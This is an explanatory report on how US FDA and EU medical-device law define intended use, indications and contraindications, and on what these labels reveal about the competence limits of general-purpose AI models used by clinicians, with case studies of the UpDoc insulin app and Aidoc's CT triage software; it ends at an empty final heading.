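# Intended-use statements and competence boundaries for general-purpose AI models in clinical settings

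## General models in clinical work and the places where their limits are written

An intended-use statement describes what a medical product is for and in which patients; the accompanying instructions add when a clinician should not use it. Manufacturers of medical devices in the United States and the European Union must supply such statements. Doctors and nurses now also put clinical questions to general-purpose AI models, which companies build for many tasks rather than one medical purpose. These models usually come with a usage policy and a disclaimer instead of an intended-use statement. A clinician can learn from those documents what the company permits, but it is much less clear that they show where the model stops being reliable, which is its competence boundary.

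### What a general-purpose model is and how it reaches a clinician

Most general-purpose models in clinical work are large language models, programs trained on large collections of text to continue a passage. The same model can summarise a chart, translate a leaflet, draft a letter to an insurer or propose a diagnosis, depending on the request. Workum, van de Sande and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the gap*, compare such a model to a Swiss army knife.

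The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calls general-purpose models foundation models. In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion paper for an advisory committee, the FDA notes that developers typically do not create these models for an individual product or intend them as medical devices. The training data are so large that the developers cannot know everything in them. So nobody has had to decide which patients the model is for, and the FDA acknowledges that this can make the bounds of a product's intended use hard to confirm.

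General-purpose models reach clinicians by three routes. The simplest is the public chatbot, which a doctor opens on a phone or an office computer. When it launched its healthcare products, OpenAI (2026), which makes ChatGPT, wrote that many clinicians "rely on their own tools" because their organisations adopt AI too slowly. A hospital where this happens may have no agreement with the model provider and may not know that its clinicians are using the model.

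Model providers also make versions for clinical work. OpenAI has offered ChatGPT for Healthcare to hospitals since January 2026 and ChatGPT for Clinicians, free to verified US clinicians, since April. Anthropic offers Claude for Healthcare, which connects its existing models to medical databases and coding systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Anthropic launches Claude for Healthcare to turbocharge AI efficiency at health systems*. Clinicians have been able to query patient records in ChatGPT for Healthcare since September 2026, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced in *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* that it had added agents that operate other healthcare programs.

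On the third route, another company connects its own software to the model and sells the result, so the clinician may never see the model provider's name. Abridge and Ambience, for example, both build on OpenAI's models and sell products that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Some of these products are medical devices. One is the diabetes app UpDoc, in which a language model handles the conversation with the patient while a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose, as the law firm Steptoe explains.

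### How many clinicians use them

News reports give two different headline figures from the most quoted survey, the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which 1,692 physicians answered in January and early February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that 72 percent of US doctors use AI in clinical practice, while Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians* puts it at 81 percent.

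The survey listed 17 uses of AI and asked physicians which ones they currently use in their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered, 72 percent chose at least one, and another 9 percent were unsure which AI uses their practice offered. The Association's chart combines these groups into 81 percent with "any awareness or use". Its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, omits awareness and states that over 80 percent of physicians use AI professionally.

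| Survey year | Picked at least one AI use | Uncertain what their practice offers | No use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 38% | not an option | 62% |
| 2024 | 48% | 18% | 34% |
| 2026 | 72% | 9% | 19% |

72 percent is the better figure both for actual use and for comparison with 2023, when the questionnaire had no "uncertain" option. By that comparison, use has nearly doubled. The comparison is still not exact, because the list of uses grew from 15 to 17 and the 2026 results include some partly completed questionnaires.

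Neither number is specific to general-purpose models, because the question covered all kinds of AI. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39 percent, up from 13 percent in 2024. Assistive diagnosis was at 17 percent.

Other surveys asked which tools clinicians use. *Clinician of the Future 2026*, Elsevier's global survey of doctors and nurses, found that 49 percent used AI for work. Among those users, 56 percent used generalist tools frequently or always, and 34 percent used tools made for clinical use that often, up from 22 percent a year earlier. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians' AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes* reports a March 2026 survey of 1,165 physicians in seven countries, in which 83 percent used ChatGPT, though that figure may combine several versions of the product. The totals differ too much between surveys to establish one adoption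 rate, but the surveys agree that general chatbots are a large part of what clinicians use.

All of this evidence is self-reported. The best source on actual queries is a study in *JAMA* of 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners on OpenEvidence, an AI platform for clinical information. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Of the queries, 51.9 percent concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment and management. Clinicians often asked about areas outside their own specialty. OpenEvidence is a medical product, so the proportions may not apply to ChatGPT. But if clinicians use general chatbots in the same way, they often ask about areas where they are less equipped to notice a wrong answer.

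### Devices, clearance and the parties

US law defines medical devices partly by their intended purpose. The definition covers instruments, machines and similar articles, including software, intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, but it excludes certain kinds of software. According to the FDA, a generative AI tool for training clinicians is probably not a device. The agency does consider a tool a device, and intends to oversee it, if it analyses a particular patient's data and gives a clinician specific directions for treatment.

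The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk and generally exempts the lowest-risk ones from review before sale. For a low- to moderate-risk device that resembles one already lawfully on the market, the manufacturer files a premarket notification, or 510(k). The FDA then decides whether the new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one, called the predicate. If no predicate exists, the manufacturer can make a De Novo request, which asks the agency to classify a new type of device. High-risk devices need premarket approval, the most demanding of these three routes.

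A De Novo decision gives later products of the same type a route to market. DreaMed Advisor Pro, software that helps clinicians manage patients on insulin pumps, went through De Novo review in June 2018, according to Innolitics's copy of the record (2018). The FDA's classification database now lists insulin pump adjustment calculators as a Class II type that manufacturers can bring to market with a 510(k).

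The European Union has no central agency that clears devices, so manufacturers declare that their products meet the Medical Device Regulation by putting a CE mark on them. For most devices above the lowest risk class, an independent organisation called a notified body must first assess the manufacturer's evidence and issue a certificate. Workum and colleagues consider it impractical to get a general model approved separately for each clinical purpose, given the cost and how often the models change. They prefer regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test a model under a regulator's supervision. Their argument does not address how clinicians can know, in the meantime, which purposes anyone has checked.

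Four parties share the work of using a general model in clinical settings. The model provider develops and supplies the model. The device manufacturer is legally responsible for a product it sells as a medical device, even when the product runs on someone else's model. The hospital chooses tools, signs contracts and sets local rules, and the clinician makes the decision about the patient.

The FDA notes that a manufacturer building a device on a foundation model may struggle to find out how the provider trained the model or on what data, and that changes to the model could alter how the finished device performs. Under the agency's guidance on off-the-shelf software, the manufacturer is still responsible. If a clinician uses a chatbot directly, there may be no device manufacturer unless the law treats the model provider as one. When the American Medical Association asked physicians to rank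 seven regulatory actions that would increase their trust in AI, 31 percent put clear liability frameworks first.

### Labeling, contract and behaviour

Limits on a system's use can be written in three places. The oldest is labeling, which includes the label, instructions and other written matter that accompany a device. Labeling describes limits in terms of patients and conditions. For instance, Amalgam Rx makes software that supports insulin adjustment for adults with type 2 diabetes. According to the record reproduced by Innolitics (2024), the software is contraindicated, meaning that clinicians should not use it, in type 1 diabetes, in gestational diabetes (diabetes that first appears in pregnancy) and in anyone on an insulin pump. A manufacturer cannot simply widen such limits to enter a new market. Insulet's automated insulin dosing technology covered only type 1 diabetes until a further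 decision, which the FDA announced in a press release, added adults with type 2.

The second place where limits are written is the contract between the model provider and its customer. The contract includes the usage policy, and its terms mostly concern the customer's conduct. For example, OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Clinicians* restricts the product to licensed US clinicians, bars identifiable patient data unless a further agreement is in place, and leaves every care decision with the clinician. The only feature it lists as unsupported is image generation, and it names no disease or patient group for which clinicians should avoid the product.

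The third place is the system's behaviour during use. Designers can make a system refuse a request, warn the user that the case may be out of scope, or withhold its answer and hand the case to a human (deferral). In conventional software, this can be as simple as a form that rejects ages under 18. A general model accepts free text, so a user can put any case to it, and its output can go beyond the intended use even when the request does not. The FDA gives the example of a product meant to summarise a consultation. If the model hallucinates (generates false content), the summary may include a diagnosis that neither doctor nor patient raised, which takes the product beyond its stated use.

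These three can differ. A system may perform a task that its contract forbids, or refuse a question that the contract allows.

### One patient, two tools

Suppose a clinician wants to know how to adjust insulin for a pregnant patient with type 1 diabetes. People with this condition make little or no insulin. Too large a dose can lower their blood sugar dangerously, and too small a dose can lead to ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood that threatens mother and fetus. The right dose also changes during pregnancy. Insulin needs often dip towards the end of the first trimester and then rise through the second and third, so a dose that suits week 12 can be much too low by week 30. After the birth, insulin needs drop abruptly.

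The clinician first considers UpDoc, a narrowly labeled device. According to the FDA's decision summary, it is indicated for adults with type 2 diabetes, and Innolitics (2025) lists type 1 as a contraindication. The patient's type of diabetes alone puts them outside the stated use, regardless of the pregnancy, and the clinician can tell this without entering any glucose readings.

Looking for a better fit may not help. Advisor Pro covers type 1 diabetes, but only in patients who use a pump, so it is no use if this patient injects her insulin. Another manufacturer, Welldoc, wrote a separate version of its diabetes app for pregnant patients and pump users, but its website lists that version as not cleared by the FDA. The version's entry in AccessGUDID, the US government's device database, is titled *Welldoc App for Diabetes in Pregnancy and Insulin Pump Users* and shows it as not in commercial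 distribution.

If the clinician types the same question into a general chatbot, there is no indication to check first. The model will probably produce a fluent answer, perhaps with percentage changes to the dose, and the answer may well be right. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's model in the clinician version of ChatGPT scored 59.0 on a test of clinical tasks that OpenAI built, against 43.7 for physicians with unlimited time and web access. But that score is an average over many kinds of task and may not reflect how well the model handles this patient's case. OpenAI's description of the clinician version doesn't distinguish her case from a routine question about an adult with type 2 diabetes.

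## Intended use, indications for use and labeling in United States device law

A clinician could rule out UpDoc for the pregnant patient with type 1 diabetes by reading one line of its label. That line exists because US law requires device manufacturers to state what their products are for and how to use them safely. Several regulations together create this duty, using the similar-sounding terms "intended use", "indications for use", "adequate directions for use" and "prescription labeling". How much a clinician can infer from a label depends on the differences between these terms.

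### Intended use

Section 801.4 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for a product's labeling. "Objective" means that the FDA can infer the intent from evidence and does not have to accept the company's own account. Under the current text (eCFR, *Meaning of intended uses*, 2021), that evidence includes labeling claims, advertising, statements by the company's representatives, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021), a summary by the law firm Sidley, adds directions to the sales force, internal documents and claims the company never made in public.

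Suppose a company sells software for drafting clinical notes. Its website mentions only paperwork, but its sales staff tell hospitals that the software also suggests insulin doses. Those conversations are evidence that the company intends the software for treatment. The software's design can also be evidence, because the FDA added "design or composition" to the definition of intended use in 2021. If the software takes glucose readings and returns a dose, its design suggests that it is meant for insulin management, even if the company advertises it only for paperwork. Design is weaker evidence for a general-purpose model, because a text box that accepts any input doesn't indicate a particular purpose.

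The FDA determines a device's intended use from different evidence before and after the device goes on sale. During premarket review, it typically relies on the manufacturer's submission, especially the draft labeling, according to FDA Law Blog's *Proposed Changes to the Device Intended Use Regulation* (2017). Once the device is lawfully on the market, the agency can use the much wider range of evidence in section 801.4. A manufacturer can therefore give its device a new intended use through advertising, without changing the label.

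Manufacturers worried in particular about evidence of what they knew. The last sentence of the older version of section 801.4 required a manufacturer who knew that customers would use a device for some other purpose to supply labeling for that purpose as well. Doctors often use devices in ways the FDA has not authorised, and manufacturers usually know it, so under a literal reading, ordinary medical practice could have put manufacturers in violation.

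The FDA's 2021 final rule, *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"*, removed that sentence and added that the agency will not conclude that a firm intends an unapproved use "based solely on" the firm's knowledge that health care providers use the device that way. The marked-up text in King & Spalding's *FDA Finalizes Intended Use Regulations* shows that the rule also loosened the link between evidence and intent, replacing "is determined by" with "may be shown by".

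Because of the word "solely", the FDA can still count a firm's knowledge alongside other evidence. The limit also applies only to devices that the FDA has authorised or exempted from premarket notification. A general chatbot is normally neither, so its provider cannot rely on the limit.

Section 801.4 also covers resale. A distributor or seller who intends a product for different uses than its supplier did must provide labeling for the new uses. By the same logic, a company that sells another firm's general-purpose model for insulin dosing must label it for that use, even if the model provider never mentioned medicine.

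### Indications, directions and prescription labeling

Indications for use are more specific than intended use. In an application for premarket approval, they describe the disease or condition that the device will diagnose, treat, prevent, cure or mitigate, and the patients it is for, according to the copy of section 814.20 on LegalFix. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires the statement of intended use in a 510(k) summary to include a similar description, so the two terms overlap in practice. For example, under "intended use", the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc refers the reader to the indications.

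When the FDA compares a new device with its predicate, it requires both to have the same intended use, but their indications for use can differ if the manufacturer explains why the differences are not critical to the intended use. For example, Aidoc, a radiology software company, compared a product that checks CT scans for 11 findings with an earlier one that checks for a single finding. The intended use of both is to flag urgent scans so that specialists read them sooner.

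Under an older FDA guidance document on device labeling, an indication identifies a target population, and valid scientific evidence must show that the device gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of that population without unreasonable risk. Even by this demanding standard, an indication is a claim about the population, not about each member. Many manufacturers also reach the market by showing equivalence to a predicate device, some without a clinical study of the new device.

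Device law separately requires adequate directions for use, which the eCFR's *Medical devices; adequate directions for use* defines as directions "under which the layman can use a device safely" and for its intended purposes. Directions can be inadequate because they omit a use, a dose, the timing or the method of application. The uses they must cover include those the manufacturer promotes in advertising and, except for some professional devices, those for which people commonly use the device.

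Untrained people cannot use some devices safely, however good the directions are. The FDA therefore exempts prescription devices from the layperson's standard if they meet the conditions in section 801.109. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the labeling must give licensed practitioners the information they need to use the device safely, including indications, hazards, contraindications, side effects and precautions. It must also cover every purpose for which the manufacturer advertises the device, so a company cannot lawfully advertise uses that the labeling omits. UpDoc is a prescription device that patients operate at home, so its instructions have to work for both the clinician and the patient.

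### Contraindications and off-label use

A contraindication applies where the risk of using a device clearly outweighs any benefit clinicians could expect. It is a stronger statement than leaving a group out of the indications, which a manufacturer may do simply because it has no evidence for that group or sees no market there. The FDA's public documents on UpDoc contain examples of both.

| Patient | Wording in the public record | Position |
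|---|---|---|
| Adult with type 2 diabetes | Matches the indication | Within the stated use |
| 16-year-old with type 2 diabetes | Below the minimum age of 18 | Off-label |
| Adult with gestational diabetes | Condition not listed | Off-label |
| Pregnant adult with type 2 diabetes | Age and condition match; no mention of pregnancy | Within the wording |
| Adult with type 1 diabetes | Should not use UpDoc | Contraindicated |

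The most awkward case is a pregnant adult with type 2 diabetes, because her insulin needs can change quickly and the indication does not exclude her. UpDoc's full instructions for clinicians may address pregnancy, but a clinician who reads only the indication would find no reason to rule her out.

Off-label use is generally lawful for the clinician. Under the practice-of-medicine rule in section 1006 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, nothing in the Act limits a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer a legally marketed device for any condition within a legitimate relationship with the patient. Supporters of the rule argue that doctors know things about their patients that no label can anticipate. The FDA Law Blog post, for instance, describes the FDA and the medical profession as sharing responsibility for the safety and effectiveness of devices.

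The rule does not protect a clinician from a malpractice claim or from the hospital's policy. It also does not lift the ban on manufacturers promoting unapproved uses. For example, a doctor may prescribe UpDoc for a 16-year-old, but the company may not advertise it for 16-year-olds.

The term "off-label" applies only to products with an authorised label. If a clinician asks a general chatbot about insulin and the model provider's usage policy forbids the question, the clinician has broken a contract rather than used a device off-label.

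### When a broad or silent label is not enough

Manufacturers often prefer a broad indication because it covers more customers. The question of how far a broad indication reaches long predates AI. The FDA guidance *General/Specific Intended Use* ranks indications by how specific they are. An indication becomes more specific when the manufacturer narrows it by function, target population, organ, tissue type, disease or analyte (the substance a test measures).

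A manufacturer with clearance for a surgical laser that cuts soft tissue might want to sell it for removing a particular liver tumour. The old indication arguably covers this narrower one, but the new indication also implies that patients with that tumour benefit from the treatment, which the manufacturer did not have to show for a general cutting tool. The FDA therefore considers, among other things, whether the specific use brings new risks and whether it makes the device a treatment rather than a tool. If the change is large enough, the specific use becomes a new intended use, and the old predicate no longer supports a 510(k).

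In a footnote to the guidance, the FDA declines to settle when a manufacturer may treat a specific use as already covered by a general clearance, and refers readers to its guidance on changes to existing devices.

The same reasoning applies even more strongly to general-purpose models. A statement that a model "supports clinicians" is about as general as an indication could be, and it is not evidence that anyone has tested the model on insulin in pregnancy. A laser's general function is easy to describe and test, but no comparable test of "answering clinical questions" could cover all the specific uses that phrase includes.

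In a 510(k) review, the FDA must normally judge a device's intended use from the proposed labeling. Sometimes, though, the agency expects clinicians to use the device in a way the labeling omits. Section 513(i)(1)(E) of the Act lets the head of the FDA's device centre require an additional statement of limitation in the labeling, after offering to consult the manufacturer. The head of the centre must find in writing that the omitted use is reasonably likely and could cause harm. If the manufacturer adds the statement and the device otherwise qualifies, the FDA clears it.

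Doctors often placed biliary stents, small tubes that hold bile ducts open, in arteries instead, for example, so the FDA required the labels to state that their safety and effectiveness there had not been established. The FDA could use the same power on AI products. It might require a manufacturer that submits software for summarising consultations to state that the output has not been evaluated as a diagnosis.

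This power depends on a 510(k) submission, so the FDA cannot use it on a chatbot whose provider never files one. UpDoc's type 1 exclusion probably comes from the labeling the company itself proposed rather than from this power, because the clearance letter contains no finding of this kind.

### What the FDA wants in the labeling of AI devices

None of these rules mentions AI. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on what manufacturers of AI devices should submit and what their labeling should contain. The draft recommends that labeling disclose the use of AI, explain how the AI serves the intended use, and describe the inputs the model needs, how users should interpret its output and how much of the task the device automates. It also recommends that manufacturers describe the data they used to develop and test the model,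 report its performance and list its known limitations.

Of these items, the list of limitations comes closest to a competence boundary. For example, an indication can state that a device is for adults with pneumonia, and the list of limitations can add that the test data included few patients with a rare form of the disease. A clinician treating a patient with that form would then know that the reported accuracy might not apply.

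The draft also suggests a model card, a short, structured summary of what a model is for, how its developers tested it and what its limits are. AI researchers proposed model cards to document AI models in general. The FDA includes an example for devices but does not require the format. A card could help a clinician find the relevant limits quickly, but a card for a model with thousands of possible uses would lack most of the test results, because the manufacturer would never have produced them.

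The FDA issued the document as a draft for public comment and put it on its list of guidance to finish in fiscal year 2026. A final version would appear in the agency's guidance database and may differ from the draft. Guidance does not bind manufacturers, whether draft or final, but most follow it closely because FDA reviewers do. The recommendations apply to devices, so a model provider has no reason to follow them if its product is not a device, for instance because the decision-support exclusion applies.

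### UpDoc: a narrow device with a conversational front

The FDA cleared UpDoc on December 23, 2025, under the number K253281. The predicate was d-Nav, an older program that also calculates the next insulin dose for adults with type 2 diabetes. In its clearance letter, the FDA (2025) placed UpDoc under the regulation "Predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", which it also uses for other drug-dose calculators, so a device's official category can be a poor guide to its use.

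A clinician first enters a treatment plan that specifies the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rules for adjusting them and the glucose targets. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, doses taken and symptoms by typing or talking to the app. The software computes the next dose from the clinician's plan. It changes a dose by no more than 20 percent unless the clinician sets a different limit.

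The software follows a fixed rule when a patient reports a symptom. If the plan covers the symptom, the software may either change the dose or lock and tell the patient to seek medical attention. If the plan does not cover the symptom, the software always locks. This simple form of deferral does not require the software to assess how dangerous an unfamiliar symptom is.

The rule works only if the software records the symptom correctly. A patient may say "my hands keep shaking" rather than use the plan's name for the symptom. The regulatory consultancy Innolitics argues in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that if fixed code calculates the dose, the main danger from a language model is that it extracts the wrong facts from the conversation. If the app records a glucose reading of 180 as 80, even a reliable algorithm could calculate the wrong dose. The FDA's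 public documents give no error rate for this step.

They also do not mention a language model. The decision summary names a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)" but does not explain how it works. In June 2026, however, UpDoc (2026) announced clearance for the first medical device software with "patient-facing large language models". According to Innolitics, press reports in 2024 named OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's MedLM among the models behind the company's technology.

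Innolitics was not sure whether the June announcement concerned K253281 or a newer clearance. Two law firms, Steptoe and McGuireWoods (in *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*), connect it to the December decision. They are probably right, since the December record already describes voice and chat conversations with an agent. But clinicians still cannot tell from the public record which model or version the device uses.

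#### The evidence behind the clearance

The manufacturer submitted software tests, cybersecurity tests and a study of whether patients and clinicians could operate the device safely, but did no clinical testing. The clearance is therefore based on UpDoc's software quality and its similarity to d-Nav. It does not show that patients who use UpDoc control their diabetes better than patients who don't.

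Some clinical evidence exists outside the clearance. Innolitics traces the product to a randomised trial at Stanford of a voice-based program for managing insulin prescriptions. The trial, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2023, ended in December 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, so it cannot have tested a product built on the models in the 2024 reports.

#### Planned changes

The FDA also approved a predetermined change control plan for UpDoc, which lets the manufacturer make listed changes later without another 510(k). The FDA decision summary announces six categories of change but lists five, and the manufacturer's own summary also gives five:

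- adjustments to default values and clinical definitions
- new insulin products
- further insulin-dosing features
- changes to the interface, including new languages
- new ways of entering data

Every change must keep the insulin dosing logic deterministic (the same inputs always produce the same dose) and leave the core clinical decision-making unaltered. The updated software must pass all its automated tests. UpDoc must also tell users about changes, through summaries in the app and the clinician's portal and through updated labeling.

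These conditions protect the calculation much better than the conversation. None of the five categories clearly covers replacing the language model. The manufacturer assesses whether a change outside the plan needs a new submission, and must file one if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness or is a major change in intended use. Whether switching to a newer model meets that test would depend on how well the company had measured the new model's ability to record what patients report. Adding Spanish or Mandarin is within the plan, though a language model may understand patients less reliably in one language than in another.

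#### The announcement and the label

The company's announcement covers much more than insulin instructions. It describes a platform that can adjust medications, facilitate laboratory orders and coordinate with care teams, and calls the platform FDA-cleared. Some of these functions may not need clearance, because purely administrative software is usually not a device. But a hospital that read only the announcement could easily overestimate how much the FDA reviewed. Such public statements also count as evidence of intended use under section 801.4, so a manufacturer has a legal reason to keep them consistent with its label.

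### Aidoc: a foundation model with a list of findings

UpDoc has one narrow task. Aidoc's product shows how a manufacturer can write indications for a model that could in principle do many things. On January 7, 2026, the FDA cleared BriefCase-Triage: CARE Multi-triage CT Body (K252970), which Aidoc built by further training a foundation model for medical images. The indications state that the device uses a foundation model.

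The indications for use then list the 11 findings that the device may flag, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction, injuries to the spleen, liver and kidney, and pelvic fracture. The patient must be at least 18, and the scan must show the chest, abdomen or pelvis. The device is for triage only. It can bring a scan to a specialist's attention sooner, but the specialist still has to read the full images and make the diagnosis.

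Aidoc tested each finding separately on 280 scans, and three senior radiologists determined the correct answers. The scans came from six US clinical sites, and Aidoc reported patients' ages and sexes, scanner manufacturers and the thickness of the image slices. Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the device flags, ranged from 94 percent for obstructive kidney stones to 99.3 percent for spleen injury. Specificity, the share of negative scans that it leaves unflagged, ranged from 95.7 to 99.3 percent. AuntMinnie's *Aidoc secures new FDA clearance for CT triage system* reported the averages that the company announced, 97 percent for sensitivity and 98 percent for specificity. The separate results are more useful to a clinician who suspects a kidney stone, because the device's sensitivity for obstructive stones is below its average.

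Even these results need careful interpretation, because about half of the test scans for each finding were positive, far more than in ordinary practice. Suppose that 2 percent of 10,000 scans show appendicitis. At the reported sensitivity of 97.9 percent and specificity of 97.8 percent, the device would flag about 196 of the 200 true cases and about 216 of the 9,800 other scans. More than half of its appendicitis flags would then be wrong, even with the same sensitivity and specificity as in the test. This may be acceptable for triage, since the device does not move any other scan down the queue, but it would be a serious problem if clinicians treated a flag as a diagnosis.

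Aidoc had to make another submission to broaden its product. According to the FDA letter for K253578, the company obtained a separate clearance for a version that covers four more findings, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and large aortic aneurysm. The clearance came on February 26, 2026, according to Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026). Imaging Technology News (2026) reported that the company plans to cover all CT and X-ray workflows within 18 months.

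Aidoc obtained clearance for 15 findings in about seven weeks, which partly answers the objection from Workum and colleagues that separate approval for each purpose is impractical. But whether a scan shows appendicitis is a yes-or-no question, and radiologists can agree on the answer. A similar test would be much harder to build for open questions about treatment, where good doctors may disagree and the number of possible questions is unlimited.

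Most labels give less information about the underlying technology than Aidoc's labels do. As of May 1, 2026, only two 510(k) summaries used the term "foundation model", both for Aidoc products. Innolitics identified 14 cleared devices that appeared to use foundation models or similar architectures, though its evidence for eight of them was indirect, such as press releases and research papers. Innolitics suspects that manufacturers choose familiar terms to make a device look more like its predicate.

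### What a clinician can infer from the statement

A clinician can learn from an indication which patients and conditions the manufacturer has accepted responsibility for, and that the FDA has reviewed the device for that use. For a device with a 510(k), the FDA found it substantially equivalent to a predicate device. Clearance is not an endorsement, and FDA regulations forbid manufacturers from presenting it as official approval.

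How much a clinician can infer about a device's performance depends on the evidence behind its label. From Aidoc's record, a radiologist can learn how often the device missed a kidney stone in the test and judge whether the local patients and scanners are similar to those tested. The record supports no conclusion about findings outside the 11 listed. Tumours are not on the list, so the absence of a flag is no evidence that a scan is free of them. From UpDoc's record, a clinician can infer how the software computes a dose and when it stops, but the record contains no clinical results.

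A device also does not abruptly stop working at the limits of its indication. UpDoc is indicated for adults, but its calculation is about as safe just before a patient's 18th birthday as just after. An 85-year-old with type 2 diabetes and failing kidneys is within the indication, even though kidney failure changes how long insulin stays in the body. Participants in the usability study were adults with type 2 diabetes, with varying experience of technology and of managing the disease. The public summary does not give the number who were old or had kidney disease.

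## Intended purpose and instructions for use in European Union law

A company that sells medical software in both the United States and the European Union has to state the software's use separately under each one's rules. EU law calls this statement the intended purpose. Article 2(12) of the Medical Device Regulation defines it as the use that the manufacturer gives on the label, in the instructions for use or in promotional and sales material, and specifies in its clinical evaluation (a structured review of the clinical evidence). This wording largely determines whether software is a medical device and which risk class it falls into.

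### What advertising adds

As in the United States, a manufacturer can give its product a new purpose through advertising. If a company promotes note-drafting software as a way to catch missed diagnoses, it needs a CE mark for that use. Article 7 of the Regulation also forbids manufacturers from misleading users about a device's purpose, safety or performance. For example, they may not suggest uses outside the purpose covered by the device's conformity assessment, the check against the Regulation's requirements.

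The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of member-state representatives, links Article 7 to evidence in its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025). Under the guidance, clinical evidence must support any claim about the medical purpose of software, and a manufacturer without that evidence may neither use the CE mark nor make the claim. The guidance is not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give binding interpretations of EU law.

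In July 2026, the Court limited when advertising can make a product a medical device. The case, *Diagramm Halbach*, concerned blank wristbands that hospitals print with a patient's details. The manufacturer's promotional material said that identifying patients this way could make medication, tests and blood transfusions safer, and a German association against unfair competition argued that this made the wristbands medical devices. As the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Is my product a medical device?* (2026), the Court held that a claim counts only if it concerns the product's actual use, not if it merely provides context to encourage sales. The product must also objectively perform a medical function, and a wristband only identifies the patient, as a name badge could.

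### What the instructions must contain

Annex I of the Regulation begins with the requirement that a device perform as its manufacturer intends and suit its intended purpose, according to OpenRegulatory's *Checklist*. Section 23.4 of the same annex lists what the instructions for use must contain. For software, the most relevant items are:

- the intended purpose, with indications, contraindications, patient groups and intended users
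- the device's performance characteristics and, where applicable, its expected clinical benefits
- residual risks, meaning those that remain after the manufacturer's safety measures, and what to tell patients about them
- any special training or qualifications that users need
- warnings, precautions and limitations of use
- a notice that users should report serious incidents to the manufacturer and the national authority

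Section 23.4 requires patient groups and indications "as appropriate" but does not fix how narrow they must be. A training quiz from BSI (2025), a notified body that assesses devices, offers three possible purposes for software that analyses brain scans. The broadest is "To improve patient outcomes using artificial intelligence". The second is to help healthcare professionals detect neurological disorders in adults. The narrowest covers only left temporal lobe epilepsy in men aged 40 to 45 at neurology clinics.

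A clinician could not tell from the vague version whether the software is intended for a particular patient, and the epilepsy version would exclude most people the software might help. The version for adults is probably the best of the three, but it still does not identify the disorders on which the manufacturer tested the software. If the manufacturer reports only a single accuracy figure across those disorders, it has stated a performance characteristic but has not shown where the software is weak.

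### Which software is a medical device

The Court of Justice also addressed how a medical purpose makes a product a device in two rulings older than *Diagramm Halbach*, both decided under the law that preceded the current Regulation. In *Brain Products* (2012), BioSemi had sold, without a CE mark, equipment that records electrical activity in the human brain. A competitor argued that the equipment was a medical device because it investigated a physiological process. The Court held that such equipment is a device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. It added that software does not become a device merely because people use it in a medical context.

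*Snitem* (2017) concerned Philips software that supports prescribing in intensive care and anaesthesia. It used patients' own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. The Court held that this function made the software a medical device, even though it does not act directly in or on the body. If a program combines medical and administrative modules, only the medical ones need the CE mark.

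So a product needs both a medical purpose and a function that serves it. A general chatbot arguably performs the function whenever a doctor types in a patient's details and asks for a dose, so the main dispute is over its purpose. Khan and Saeed (2026) argue in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that regulators should consider how software will foreseeably influence decisions as well as how the manufacturer describes it.

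The MDCG guidance turns the legal definition into a series of questions: whether the software does more than store, transmit or simply search for data, whether it acts for the benefit of individual patients, and whether it has a medical purpose. Under the 2019 edition, software that only provides scientific literature, medical atlases or generic treatment pathways does not count as acting for the benefit of individual patients.

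The MDCG revised the guidance in June 2025. Sobande (2025), in *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)*, found clarifications but no substantive changes. Under one clarification important for language models, a search that uses natural language processing is no longer a "simple search" if it contributes to a medical purpose, so a company cannot easily present a chatbot that searches the literature for diagnoses as a library tool. Under the revised guidance, the intended purpose should also describe every medical function of the software unambiguously.

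#### Rule 11

If software counts as a device, Rule 11 of the Regulation sets its risk class by the harm that decisions based on it could cause. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It moves to class IIb if a decision could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to class III if it could lead to death or irreversible deterioration. The Johner Institute notes that the rule also covers software that monitors the body and puts all remaining software in class I.

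Read literally, Rule 11 puts most software that advises on insulin doses in class III, because an overdose can kill. An annex to the MDCG guidance softens this by also basing the class on how much the software determines the decision, so software that guides a doctor's choice can be in a lower class than software that makes the diagnosis itself.

A broad purpose can put a product in a higher class under this rule, because the most dangerous decision it covers sets the class for the whole product. A manufacturer that wants a lower class must state a purpose that excludes the riskier decisions.

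### A fixed purpose and an open text box

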